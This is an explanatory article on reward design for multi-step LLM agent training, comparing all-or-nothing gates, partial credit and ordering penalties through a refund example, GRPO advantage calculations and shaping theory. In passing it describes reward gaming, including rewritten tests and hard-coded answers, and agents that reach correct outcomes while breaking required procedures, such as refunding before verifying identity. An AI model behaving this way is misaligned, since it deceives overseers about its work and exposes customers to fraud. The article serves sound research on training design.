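# Hard gates, partial credit and trajectory constraints: reward designs for multi-step LLM agent tasks

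## Agent tasks, rewards and the three designs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use it to train agents, which are models that can call tools, read the results and choose their next step accordingly. An agent may take dozens of steps to fix a software bug or settle a customer's complaint, and the reward design is the rule for scoring the whole attempt. The three main designs for multi-step tasks reward only complete success, reward each sub-goal the agent reaches, or take reward away when the agent acts in a forbidden order. Researchers disagree about which to use and whether to mix them.

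### Tasks, trajectories and verifiers

A task consists of a prompt that states an objective and a way to judge whether an attempt met it. The agent works in an environment, which consists of the actions it can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated shop. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, and report that a single environment imitating Excel might include hundreds of tasks.

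The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and everything the environment returned. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's message that the flight is booked is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

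A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an attempt met a condition. It may read the outcome, the trajectory or both. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark whose verifier is a short program. The program compares the final database with the one correct final database and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer asked for. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money each of two options would save. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Other conditions, such as a ban on misleading promises, require judgement about language, and designers usually use a second language model to check them. Even simple verifiers make mistakes. Anthropic mentions one that rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer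 was 96.124991….

### Why a reward is only a proxy

The reward is a number that the designer computes from the verifier's findings. The training algorithm receives no other information about the quality of an attempt, which is a problem because the designer always wants more than one number can express. For example, a shop wants its refunds to reach the right people, promptly and politely, without giving anyone's address to a stranger.

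Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\* and the reward in use as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. They attribute the gap to compression. A reward reduces many considerations to one number, so quite different behaviours can get the same score. If the verifier checks only the final answer, for example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. The gap may do little harm as long as nobody optimises the reward. But training searches for whatever scores highest, and a strong search finds bad work that scores well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model is reward gaming when it raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted, and known cases include invented reasoning and rewritten tests.

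### A refund in five steps

A small example makes the three designs easy to compare. A customer asks a shop for a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, check that the order is eligible, issue the refund and send a confirmation. It must never issue a refund before verifying identity. Suppose it makes four attempts:

- Run A does all five steps in order.
- Run B does all five steps, but issues the refund before verifying identity.
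- Run C verifies identity, looks up the order, checks eligibility and stops.
- Run D looks up the order, issues the refund without verifying anyone, and stops.

A and B leave the shop's records identical, so only the trajectory shows that in B the agent sent the money before it knew who was asking. If the customer was genuine, nobody lost anything this time, but an agent that keeps doing this will eventually pay a thief.

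Run B is a familiar kind of failure. Yao and colleagues concede that a full score on their benchmark may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return that the customer never confirmed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines an airline case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled the right duplicate bookings and scored a perfect 1.0 while breaking the required procedure. The pattern can be very common. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process, which leaves 55.5% that reached the result and broke a rule on the way. Those rules cover required disclosures as well as the order of actions, so the 55.5% includes more than runs exactly like B.

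### The three designs as formulas

For each step i from 1 to 5, let sᵢ be 1 if a run completed the step and 0 if it did not. Let V be the number of times the run broke the rule. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the reward lost per violation, here 0.5.

- The hard gate pays G = 1 if all five sᵢ equal 1, and G = 0 otherwise.
- Partial credit pays P = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.
- The trajectory constraint pays T = G − λV.

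| Run | Hard gate | Partial credit | Gate minus 0.5 per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all steps, in order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: all steps, refund before verification | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: first three steps only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: look-up and unverified refund only | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Only the constraint gives A and B different scores. The gate gives both C and D zero, although C harmed nobody and D paid money to an unknown person. Partial credit ranks C above D because C completed three steps and D completed two, which has nothing to do with the rule. If D had also sent a confirmation, it would have tied with C at 0.6.

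The first two formulas are standard in programming tasks, where unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) take the place of the five steps. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a binary reward that is 1 only if the program passes every test, and a pass-rate reward equal to the share of tests it passes. A designer can also give more weight to a hard test or an important step. In agent work, a sub-goal whose completion a verifier can check is called a checkpoint or milestone. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, which is very close to run C, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never processes the refund has still done better than one that fails at once.

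The gate in the table checks only whether the agent completed the steps, but a designer can also add the ordering rule to its conditions. Yu and colleagues do this for their overall verdict, which requires both a correct outcome and a compliant process. Run B would then score 0, the same as C and D. A penalty instead puts B between A and the failures, so the choice between the stricter gate and a penalty depends on whether a refund that broke the ordering rule should earn any credit.

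The refund call in B may be identical to the one in A, so a verifier needs the history of each run to tell them apart. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a similar rule, that a retail agent must authenticate a customer before opening an order. An earlier call to the look-up tool must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer that the call found must own the order. Without the ownership condition, an agent could verify one person and open another's order. The shop policy used in the paper is also stricter than the rule in the refund example, because it requires identification before the agent proceeds with any task. Under that policy, run D would have two violations, the look-up and the refund, and would score −1.

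This kind of constraint is much looser than a prescribed path. Anthropic warns against verifiers that require an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designer did not foresee. Five steps can be ordered in 120 ways. A verifier that requires one order rejects the other 119, whether or not they are sensible, whereas "no refund before verification" rejects only the 60 in which the refund comes first and lets the agent use any of the others.

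### How a reward becomes an update

A reward has no effect until a training algorithm turns it into a change to the model. The best-known method for doing so with language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

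advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Treat the four refund runs as one group. Under the gate the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so A and B lie 0.5 above it and C and D lie 0.5 below. The standard deviation is 0.58 and the advantages come to +0.87 and −0.87. (This is the sample formula, which divides by one less than the group size. A worked example by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, matches it. Dividing by the full group size would make every advantage here about 15% larger.)

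| Design | Mean | Standard deviation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Partial credit | 0.75 | 0.30 | +0.83 | +0.83 | −0.50 | −1.17 |
| Gate minus 0.5 per violation | 0.25 | 0.65 | +1.16 | +0.39 | −0.39 | −1.16 |

A positive advantage makes the actions in a run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, whether or not the action affected the result. Run C did its identity check correctly, but its advantage is negative under all three designs, so it makes the check less likely, while run A made the same check and makes it more likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the update is an average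 of the directions that would make each run more likely, weighted by the advantages, and that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A positive advantage for one run therefore requires a negative advantage for at least one other.

In the bottom row of the table, the penalty lowers B's advantage but leaves it positive, so training on this group still makes the premature refund somewhat more likely. B's reward is 1 − λ and the group mean is (1 − λ)/2, so B stays above the mean for any λ below 1. When λ is above 1, B falls below the mean, but C, which left the customer without a refund, rises above it. These results depend on the other runs in the group. In a group of three runs like A and one like B, any penalty would make B's advantage negative.

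Suppose a weaker agent makes four attempts, two like C and two like D. The gate gives each a reward of 0, so the mean, every difference from the mean, and the standard deviation are all 0. The advantages are then zero divided by zero. Implementations either set them to 0, the convention that *ExTra* (2026) spells out, or add a tiny constant to the denominator, as Li and colleagues do. Either way, the rewards produce no update. This is an all-fail group, and on hard tasks such groups can leave the agent with little to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses that the algorithm extracts nothing from such a group even though the verifier has scored it correctly. For tool-calling agents, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks that produce these groups "zero-variance prompts".

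Partial credit would give the same four runs rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the constraint would give them 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Both designs produce an update in favour of C.

When all runs succeed, the effect is the same as when all runs fail. If two runs are like A and two are like B, the gate and partial credit both give every run a reward of 1, so neither design discourages the premature refund in B. The constraint discourages it by giving the A runs 1 and the B runs 0.5.

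In each of these evenly split groups, the advantages are +0.87 and −0.87 whether the rewards differ by 0.2, 0.5 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, lets users turn off this division because it can bias training according to question difficulty. The trainer also logs the share of samples whose group's rewards were all the same.

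### A training reward is not an evaluation score

One program can compute both a training reward, which is used to update the model, and an evaluation score, which people use to assess the model without changing it. Barber and Denain found that laboratories use the same environments for both purposes, although one employee of a company that builds these environments said demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

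Group-relative training uses only comparisons within a group, so adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. In an evaluation, however, the score itself has to be meaningful to the reader. A designer can therefore choose one measure to train the model and another to report its performance. Li and colleagues train some models on the binary reward and others on the pass rate, then judge all of them by the same strict measure, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Comparing each model by its own training reward would not be very informative, because the average partial-credit reward is nearly always higher than the average binary reward.

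The four refund runs average 0.5 under the gate and 0.75 under partial credit, but their strict success rate, the share of runs that meet every requirement of the task, including the verification rule, is 0.25.

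## The case for rewarding only complete success

The argument for a hard gate is that it rewards an agent only for achieving what the user asked for. A customer who requests a refund wants the money, and a developer who files a bug report wants the bug fixed. Any extra reward term, such as a bonus for looking up the order, adds the designer's guess about which steps lead to success, and training then optimises for those steps as well as the outcome.

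Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent version of this argument in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They regard partial credit as an imperfect proxy for success that pulls the agent toward the proxy, whereas rewarding only fully correct runs leaves no proxy to drift toward. That last claim goes too far, because the verifier that decides whether a run passes is also a proxy. Unit tests miss bugs, and in the refund example the gate gives run B full reward. But a gate does remove one judgement, since nobody has to decide how much three steps out of five are worth.

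Their evidence is from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps and unit tests check the final state. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 90 tasks and gave a reward of 1 only when every test passed. The average success rate on the 168 standard test tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. On 417 harder tasks, some of which use apps absent from training, it rose from 19.7% to 66.1%.

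They then retrained the agent with the share of tests passed as its reward, and it did 1.8 points worse, or about three tasks out of 168. Each version was trained only once. The result shows that this agent could do without partial credit, but the difference is too small to show that partial credit does harm. Cutting the number of attempts per task from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, although it also gave the agent a quarter as many attempts to learn from. Pu and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers needed partial credit because they sampled too few attempts and got too many groups in which every attempt failed. Sampling more attempts takes a lot of compute. With 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per step, 90 training steps require about 259,000 attempts.

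Results from agents suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model reliable at tasks it could already solve with enough tries. Some researchers had argued that it does only this, and an all-or-nothing reward seems especially open to that objection because it can only reinforce successes the agent already produces. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), however, models trained with GRPO on outcomes alone stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The AppWorld agent solved 86.9% of the standard tasks with one attempt each, while its base model solved 58.9% with four.

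Advocates also say that a single reward at the end is harder to game. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about agents that build and repair web pages, gives this as the reason for rewarding each attempt only once. It adds that potential-based shaping, a classic scheme in which the designer scores every state and rewards the agent at each step with the change in score, reduces to a single reward for the final state under plain GRPO. The changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, all attempts at a task start from the same state, and plain GRPO uses only each attempt's total. This supports giving the reward at the end but leaves open whether it should be all-or-nothing. The web-page reward comes partly from learned judges, and a designer could give partial credit once, at the end.

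### From DeepSeek-R1 to the agents of 2026

Outcome rewards became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check the final answer and its format. It had also tried a learned model that scores each reasoning step, and gave three reasons for dropping it. First, steps were hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step was correct was difficult because automatic labels were poor and human labelling did not scale. Third, a learned scorer was prone to reward gaming and needed retraining as the main model changed.

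These are good reasons to avoid learned step scores, but they apply much less to checkpoints in agent work. Whether an agent has verified a customer's identity, for example, is well defined, and a program can check it from the log.

Several training reports from 2026 still base the reward mainly on an all-or-nothing outcome, mostly for software repair. *SWE-Universe* (2026) rewards the model according to whether a test script passes. Trained with this reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from about 32% to 42% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a set of real software issues in several programming languages. The developers also applied the method to their flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a patch earns 1 only if it passes both the tests that the bug had broken and the tests that already passed.

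*Intern-S2-Preview* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) follows the same rule for software tasks, then adjusts how much credit each message in a run receives. A program checks for definite errors, such as a malformed tool call, and gives the offending message a weight between −1 and 1. Training multiplies the message's advantage by that weight, but only in runs with a positive advantage. If a successful run has an advantage of +0.87 and one of its messages gets a weight of −0.5, that message's advantage becomes about −0.44, so the update discourages it but still encourages the rest of the run. Failed runs gain nothing from this step, so the outcome alone still decides whether the task counts as solved.

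Other developers also reward how a model carries out the task. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a small model also earns turn-by-turn scores for accurate tool calls and for finding useful information. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used extra rewards only temporarily for Kimi K2.5, which hands out work to sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the model's reward included bonuses for running sub-agents in parallel and for getting them to finish, but the developers shrank both to zero during training, so that only the task outcome counted by the end.

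The popularity of hard gates in software repair is weak evidence that they are the best design, because repositories come with test suites that make a pass or fail verdict unusually easy to get.

### How a mediocre result can stall training

A stronger argument for the gate is that paying for a mediocre result can delay a better one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified learner. The learner faces one prompt and has a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has an adjustable number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: the probability of an output is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Training changes each logit at the rate

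rate = probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

The term in brackets is the output's advantage. The formula multiplies this advantage by the output's probability, so a common output with a modest advantage can gain probability faster than a rare output with a large one.

Suppose the best output earns 1 and has a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre output earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.2, and all the others earn −1 and share the remaining 0.79. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The best output's logit therefore rises at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.0162, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, which is about 17 times as fast. If the designer scores the mediocre output −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98 and the picture changes:

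| Output | Starting probability | Logit rate, mediocre output earns 0.8 | Logit rate, mediocre output earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | +0.0162 | +0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | +0.2840 | −0.0040 |
| All others combined | 0.79 | −0.3002 | −0.0158 |

With the lower score, the mediocre output's logit falls slightly and the best output is the only one that gains.

The early lead matters more because the learner corrects it more slowly as the mediocre output becomes more probable. If the mediocre output has reached a probability of 0.999, and the remainder is split evenly between the best output and the bad ones, the best output has a probability of 0.0005. The average reward is about 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only 0.2. Its logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.0001, about 160 times more slowly than at the start.

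The theorem compares how long the two versions take to get close to the maximum reward. If the mediocre output keeps its 0.8, the time is at least a constant times 1/p^(14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability. If the mediocre output gets the minimum score, the time is at most another constant times 1/p. As p shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit, and in that sense the mediocre output can stall training for arbitrarily long. But the proven ratio between the times grows slowly, since making p ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by about 12 and the second by 10.

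The proof assumes one prompt, a linear softmax policy (the simple learner described above) and exact gradients, so every possible output contributes to each update, however rare it is. It also restricts the starting probabilities. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must start below about one in a million. The worked example meets neither condition, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not covered by the theorem. The constants are also so loose that, with these rewards, the two bounds guarantee a delay only if p is below roughly 10⁻⁷⁷.

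The simulations in the paper are therefore more informative about ordinary cases. They use the same three rewards, with a mediocre output that starts at a probability of 0.5 and a best output that starts at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. In each case, the learner first favored the mediocre output and stagnated, for longer when the best output was rarer. When the mediocre output earned −1, the learner moved directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced exact gradients with sampled outputs, as real training does.

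The main theorem also assumes that outputs are unrelated, so that making one more likely does nothing to help another. This assumption matters a great deal for agents. In the refund example, run C shares its first three steps with run A, so an agent that learns those steps has learned most of the full task. Shang and colleagues also analyse related outputs. When the mediocre and best outputs are similar, rewarding the mediocre one does not necessarily delay learning the best one, and when they are extremely similar, the learner may need the mediocre reward to reach the best output at all. When making the mediocre output more likely makes the best one less likely, the delay gets worse and can become permanent. Partial credit is therefore most dangerous for an agent when the easy way to earn it leads away from the full solution, for example when a hard-coded answer passes most of the tests.

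### The IFBench experiment

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, using IFBench, a collection of writing instructions that a program can check. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps and sampled 96 responses per prompt. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed with one that gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

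When the model started out noticeably better at one instruction than the other, training with partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to follow both. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same pattern.

However, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs in this setting, according to an appendix. In the other half, the model learned neither. If following one instruction is worth half as much as following both, the two rewards perform about equally on average, because the all-or-nothing reward yields 1 or 0 with equal chance and the other reliably yields about 0.5. A developer who can do several runs and keep the best one would still prefer the all-or-nothing reward.

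Two pairs of instructions in the appendix do not fit the prediction, because partial credit taught the model both instructions quickly even though it began much better at one of them. The all-or-nothing reward worked as well for one pair but failed for the other. Shang and colleagues say that such failures often occur when the model almost never follows both instructions at the start. A gap in starting ability is therefore a warning sign about partial credit, but it is not enough to decide which reward to use. The experiment involved single responses of at most 512 tokens (word pieces), without tools or intermediate steps, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

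### What a wrongly rejected success costs

A hard gate magnifies the effect of false negatives, where the verifier rejects a run that succeeded. For example, suppose four refund attempts include two like run A, one like C and one like D. With a correct verifier, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both A runs have an advantage of +0.87. If one of the five checks fails by mistake on the second A run, perhaps because the confirmation email arrived late, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The rejected run's advantage drops to −0.5, the same as that of the run that sent money to a stranger, and the update discourages five correct steps.

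Under partial credit, the same mistake lowers the run's reward by 0.2. The group's rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the run keeps an advantage of +0.39. The gate does even worse if the rejected run was the only success in its group, because the mistake then creates an all-fail group.

The risk of wrongly failing a perfect run grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly rejects correct work 2% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect run passes all the checks 90% of the time when there are five and only 67% of the time when there are twenty. With partial credit, its average score is 0.98 in both cases.

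Random errors mostly slow training, since they lower the average reward of every successful method by the same proportion. Systematic errors are worse, because a verifier that always rejects one valid kind of answer, like the one that rejected 96.12, trains the agent to stop giving answers of that kind.

Developers who use gates try to separate an agent's failures from failures of their own systems. Pu and colleagues drop a crashed run from its group if their servers caused the crash, but score it 0 if the agent caused it, for example with an endless loop. *SWE-Master* leaves out runs whose isolated environment failed to start, and *Intern-S2-Preview* tracks unreadable verifier output separately from real failures. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes screening synthetic environments against a set of quality criteria before training starts.

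A gate can also reject good work because of a condition that has little to do with the task. *SWE-Master* describes agents that kept re-checking their patch until they ran out of time or steps, so they never submitted it and received no reward. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. In response, the developers relaxed only the submission requirement. They tested the unsubmitted patch and gave a scaled reward if it passed every test.

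Published false-negative rates for agent verifiers are hard to find, so a designer who plans to use a gate would benefit from reading a sample of rejected runs and counting how many should have passed.

### Early successes and half-finished work

An agent can learn nothing from a gate until it succeeds at least occasionally. The AppWorld agent met this condition from the start, since its base model already completed 22.8% of the standard tasks under the training limits. Other developers meet it by choosing suitable tasks. Before training, *SWE-Universe* runs the base model and removes tasks that are too hard or too easy. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that short, relatively easy tasks gave a compact model steadier training and larger gains than hard ones. Making more attempts per task also helps, but may not be enough. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) samples 64, yet an agent that succeeds 1% of the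 time would still produce no success in about half of the groups of that size.

This condition limits the mediocre-output theorem's support for the gate. The theorem's guarantee holds only when the best output is so rare that real training would almost never sample it, which would leave an all-or-nothing reward with nothing to reinforce. Shang and colleagues recommend the gate only when there is some chance of full success at the start. When that chance is close to zero, they point to earlier work in which starting with partial rewards and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

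Critics also object that a gate penalises the good steps in a failed run, such as the identity check in run C. Supporters can reply that the reward should define success and that a separate method should distribute the credit. Wang and colleagues take this approach in *AdaStep*, which keeps a reward of 1 or 0 and builds on GiGPO, an earlier method that compares what happened after different attempts reached the same state. Those comparisons are noisy. In two successful attempts at one shopping task, GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the attempt that took 8 steps and −1.51 in the one that took 23. *AdaStep* relies less on a comparison when later events explain most of the difference, giving the two clicks +1.07 and +0.35. It beat GiGPO by up to 9.36 points on three benchmarks, but groups in which every attempt fails still produce no update.

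Finally, a hard gate suits the goal only if a half-finished result is worth little. In software repair, a patch that fails its tests is often useless. A half-completed database migration may be worse than none. Pu and colleagues still departed slightly from the pure gate when they applied their method to software repair, giving a reward of −0.2 to an agent that left no patch to test and 0 to one whose patch failed. The refund task is a clearer exception. Run C ends with a verified customer and an eligible order, so an employee could issue the refund in a minute. If the shop has staff to finish such cases, a reward of 0 understates the value of the agent's work.

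## The case for rewarding verified sub-goals

Supporters of partial credit point to long attempts that fail near the end, such as run C in the refund example. Under a hard gate, training discourages the correct steps in such an attempt if others in the group succeed. If every attempt fails, those steps have no effect on training. Longer tasks make both problems worse, because full successes become rarer and each failure contains more correct work.

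In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much partial progress is wasted under outcome rewards. They used GRPO with outcome rewards to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. In 39% to 47% of its attempts during training, the agent reached at least one milestone and then failed the task. When the agent took the same action in the same state in several attempts, training sometimes encouraged the action in one attempt and discouraged it in another, depending on what happened later. At the peak, this happened to more than 40% of such actions.

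In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks already come with a list of checks for the final result, and that a program can run the same checks partway through, which makes progress as verifiable as success. They make this argument in response to the objection that step-by-step rewards require someone to guess which steps matter, or to train a model to guess.

### Which actions get the credit

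A designer who rewards sub-goals still has to decide which actions receive the credit. The simplest method is to total the checkpoints when the run ends, multiply by a weight, and add the result to the final score. With a weight of 0.5, run C scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and under plain GRPO all its actions share one advantage based on that score.

Step-level credit goes to the action, or the series of actions, that reached the checkpoint. Training can then reinforce the identity check while discouraging the decision to stop.

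Potential-based shaping also adds a bonus at each step, but it subtracts the bonus when the agent loses progress or the run ends. Researchers often use "shaping" loosely for any extra reward, but only this form has a general proof that it leaves the goal of training unchanged.

### Potential-based shaping

The proof is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state s a number, for instance the share of the task that is complete. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

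bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later count γ times as much. Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If the designer fixes the potential at the end of every run at zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the run started, so it adds the same amount to the return of every policy (rule for choosing actions) and does not change which policy is best.

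With γ = 1 and Φ equal to the share of the five steps completed, run C receives these bonuses:

| Action in run C | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Look up order | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Check eligibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Stop | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The total is 0. Run D completed two steps and gets +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, which also total 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives the general result that if only reaching the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, all runs that miss the goal have the same return.

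The shop's database may not record that the agent verified someone, so the potential Φ has to depend on the history of the run. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the whole history of states.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The exceptions are adding a constant to the reward and multiplying it by a positive factor.

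Because the attempts in a GRPO group share a starting state, shaping with γ = 1 adds the same constant to every total and leaves the advantages exactly as they were. An all-fail group still produces no update. (The web-page agents' shaping reduced to a reward for the final state because it kept the final potential instead of setting it to zero.)

Shaping can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. PPO's second network, for example, can register the +0.2 as soon as the identity check succeeds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* analyzes a family of algorithms that estimate the value of each action. It shows that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. True shaping therefore gives the learner a head start without changing its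 goal.

### Credit that survives a failed run

Most recent methods for LLM agents don't take back the bonus at the end, so run C keeps its 0.6. The total bonus is then γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's choices through the last state s_T. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising this total is not the same as maximising the original reward.

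Suppose an agent has two strategies for a difficult kind of refund. The ambitious one completes all five steps 10% of the time and otherwise completes none. The cautious one always completes the first three steps and never issues the refund. Under the gate, the ambitious strategy averages 0.1 and the cautious one 0. If the designer adds half the fraction of steps completed to the reward, the ambitious strategy averages 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the cautious one 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The best policy is now to stop after three steps. The ambitious strategy stays ahead only if the weight on progress is below 0.2.

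*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving each milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which runs score best. Bonuses that repeat at every step are worse because they can favour an agent that delays finishing.

Ma and colleagues deliberately keep the credit and prove two weaker guarantees for their reward, which is 1 for success plus c times the progress made. First, every success scores higher than every failure at the same task, because a success gets the extra 1 and at least as much progress credit. Second, if some policy can complete the task with certainty, the policies with the highest average score are exactly those that always succeed. The refund example does not meet this condition, since the better strategy works only 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their training tasks do meet it, because the environment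 is deterministic and every task has a reference solution. But a small model in the middle of training may be far from always succeeding, and the proof does not show which of its current behaviors the reward will reinforce.

They also explain why they do not set the final potential to zero. Doing so would restore the 1999 guarantee, but whole-run scores would no longer reflect progress, and groups in which every run fails would again have zero advantages. A designer who compares whole runs therefore has to choose between keeping the guarantee and learning from progress in failed runs.

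### How BEACON credits each stretch of a run

BEACON, a method proposed by Wang, Yan and colleagues, first detects milestones. After each action, a program checks whether the environment's response shows that the agent has completed a sub-goal. In ALFWorld, it checks for text confirming, for example, that the agent picked up an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. BEACON then cuts a run that reaches K milestones into K + 1 segments, the last of which contains whatever the agent did after its last milestone.

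Next, BEACON gives credit to the actions in each completed segment. The action that reaches the milestone earns the full milestone reward, and each earlier action earns 0.95 times as much as the one after it. If the milestone reward is 1 and the agent needs three actions to verify a customer, the actions earn 0.90, 0.95 and 1. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.

BEACON then computes each action's advantage by adding a trajectory-level advantage and a segment-level advantage. The trajectory-level advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends only on whether the run succeeded. The segment-level advantage is the action's reward minus the average reward per action among runs that reached the same milestone.

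Suppose one run verifies the customer in three actions and another takes seven. Their rewards per action average 0.951 and 0.862, so 0.906, the mean of the two, is subtracted from each action's reward. The last action before the milestone then gets +0.09 in both runs. The first action gets about 0 in the quick run and −0.17 in the slow one, so training discourages the detour. Nothing that happens after verification changes these numbers. Ignoring later events makes sense if the rest of the task depends on having reached the milestone and hardly at all on how the agent got there. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this may hold only roughly, for instance when a slow start uses up time that the agent needs later.

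The subtraction compares only runs that reached the milestone, so the segment-level advantage favours actions close to the milestone and runs that got there quickly. It does not favour a run merely for getting further than the others. Without the 0.95 decay, all actions in a completed segment earn the same reward, which the subtraction cancels, leaving only the outcome. That version scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, almost the same as GRPO's 72.8%, and 64.1% on WebShop, against GRPO's 56.8%. The formula does not explain the WebShop gap, which may reflect variation between single training runs.

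### What BEACON achieved on ALFWorld

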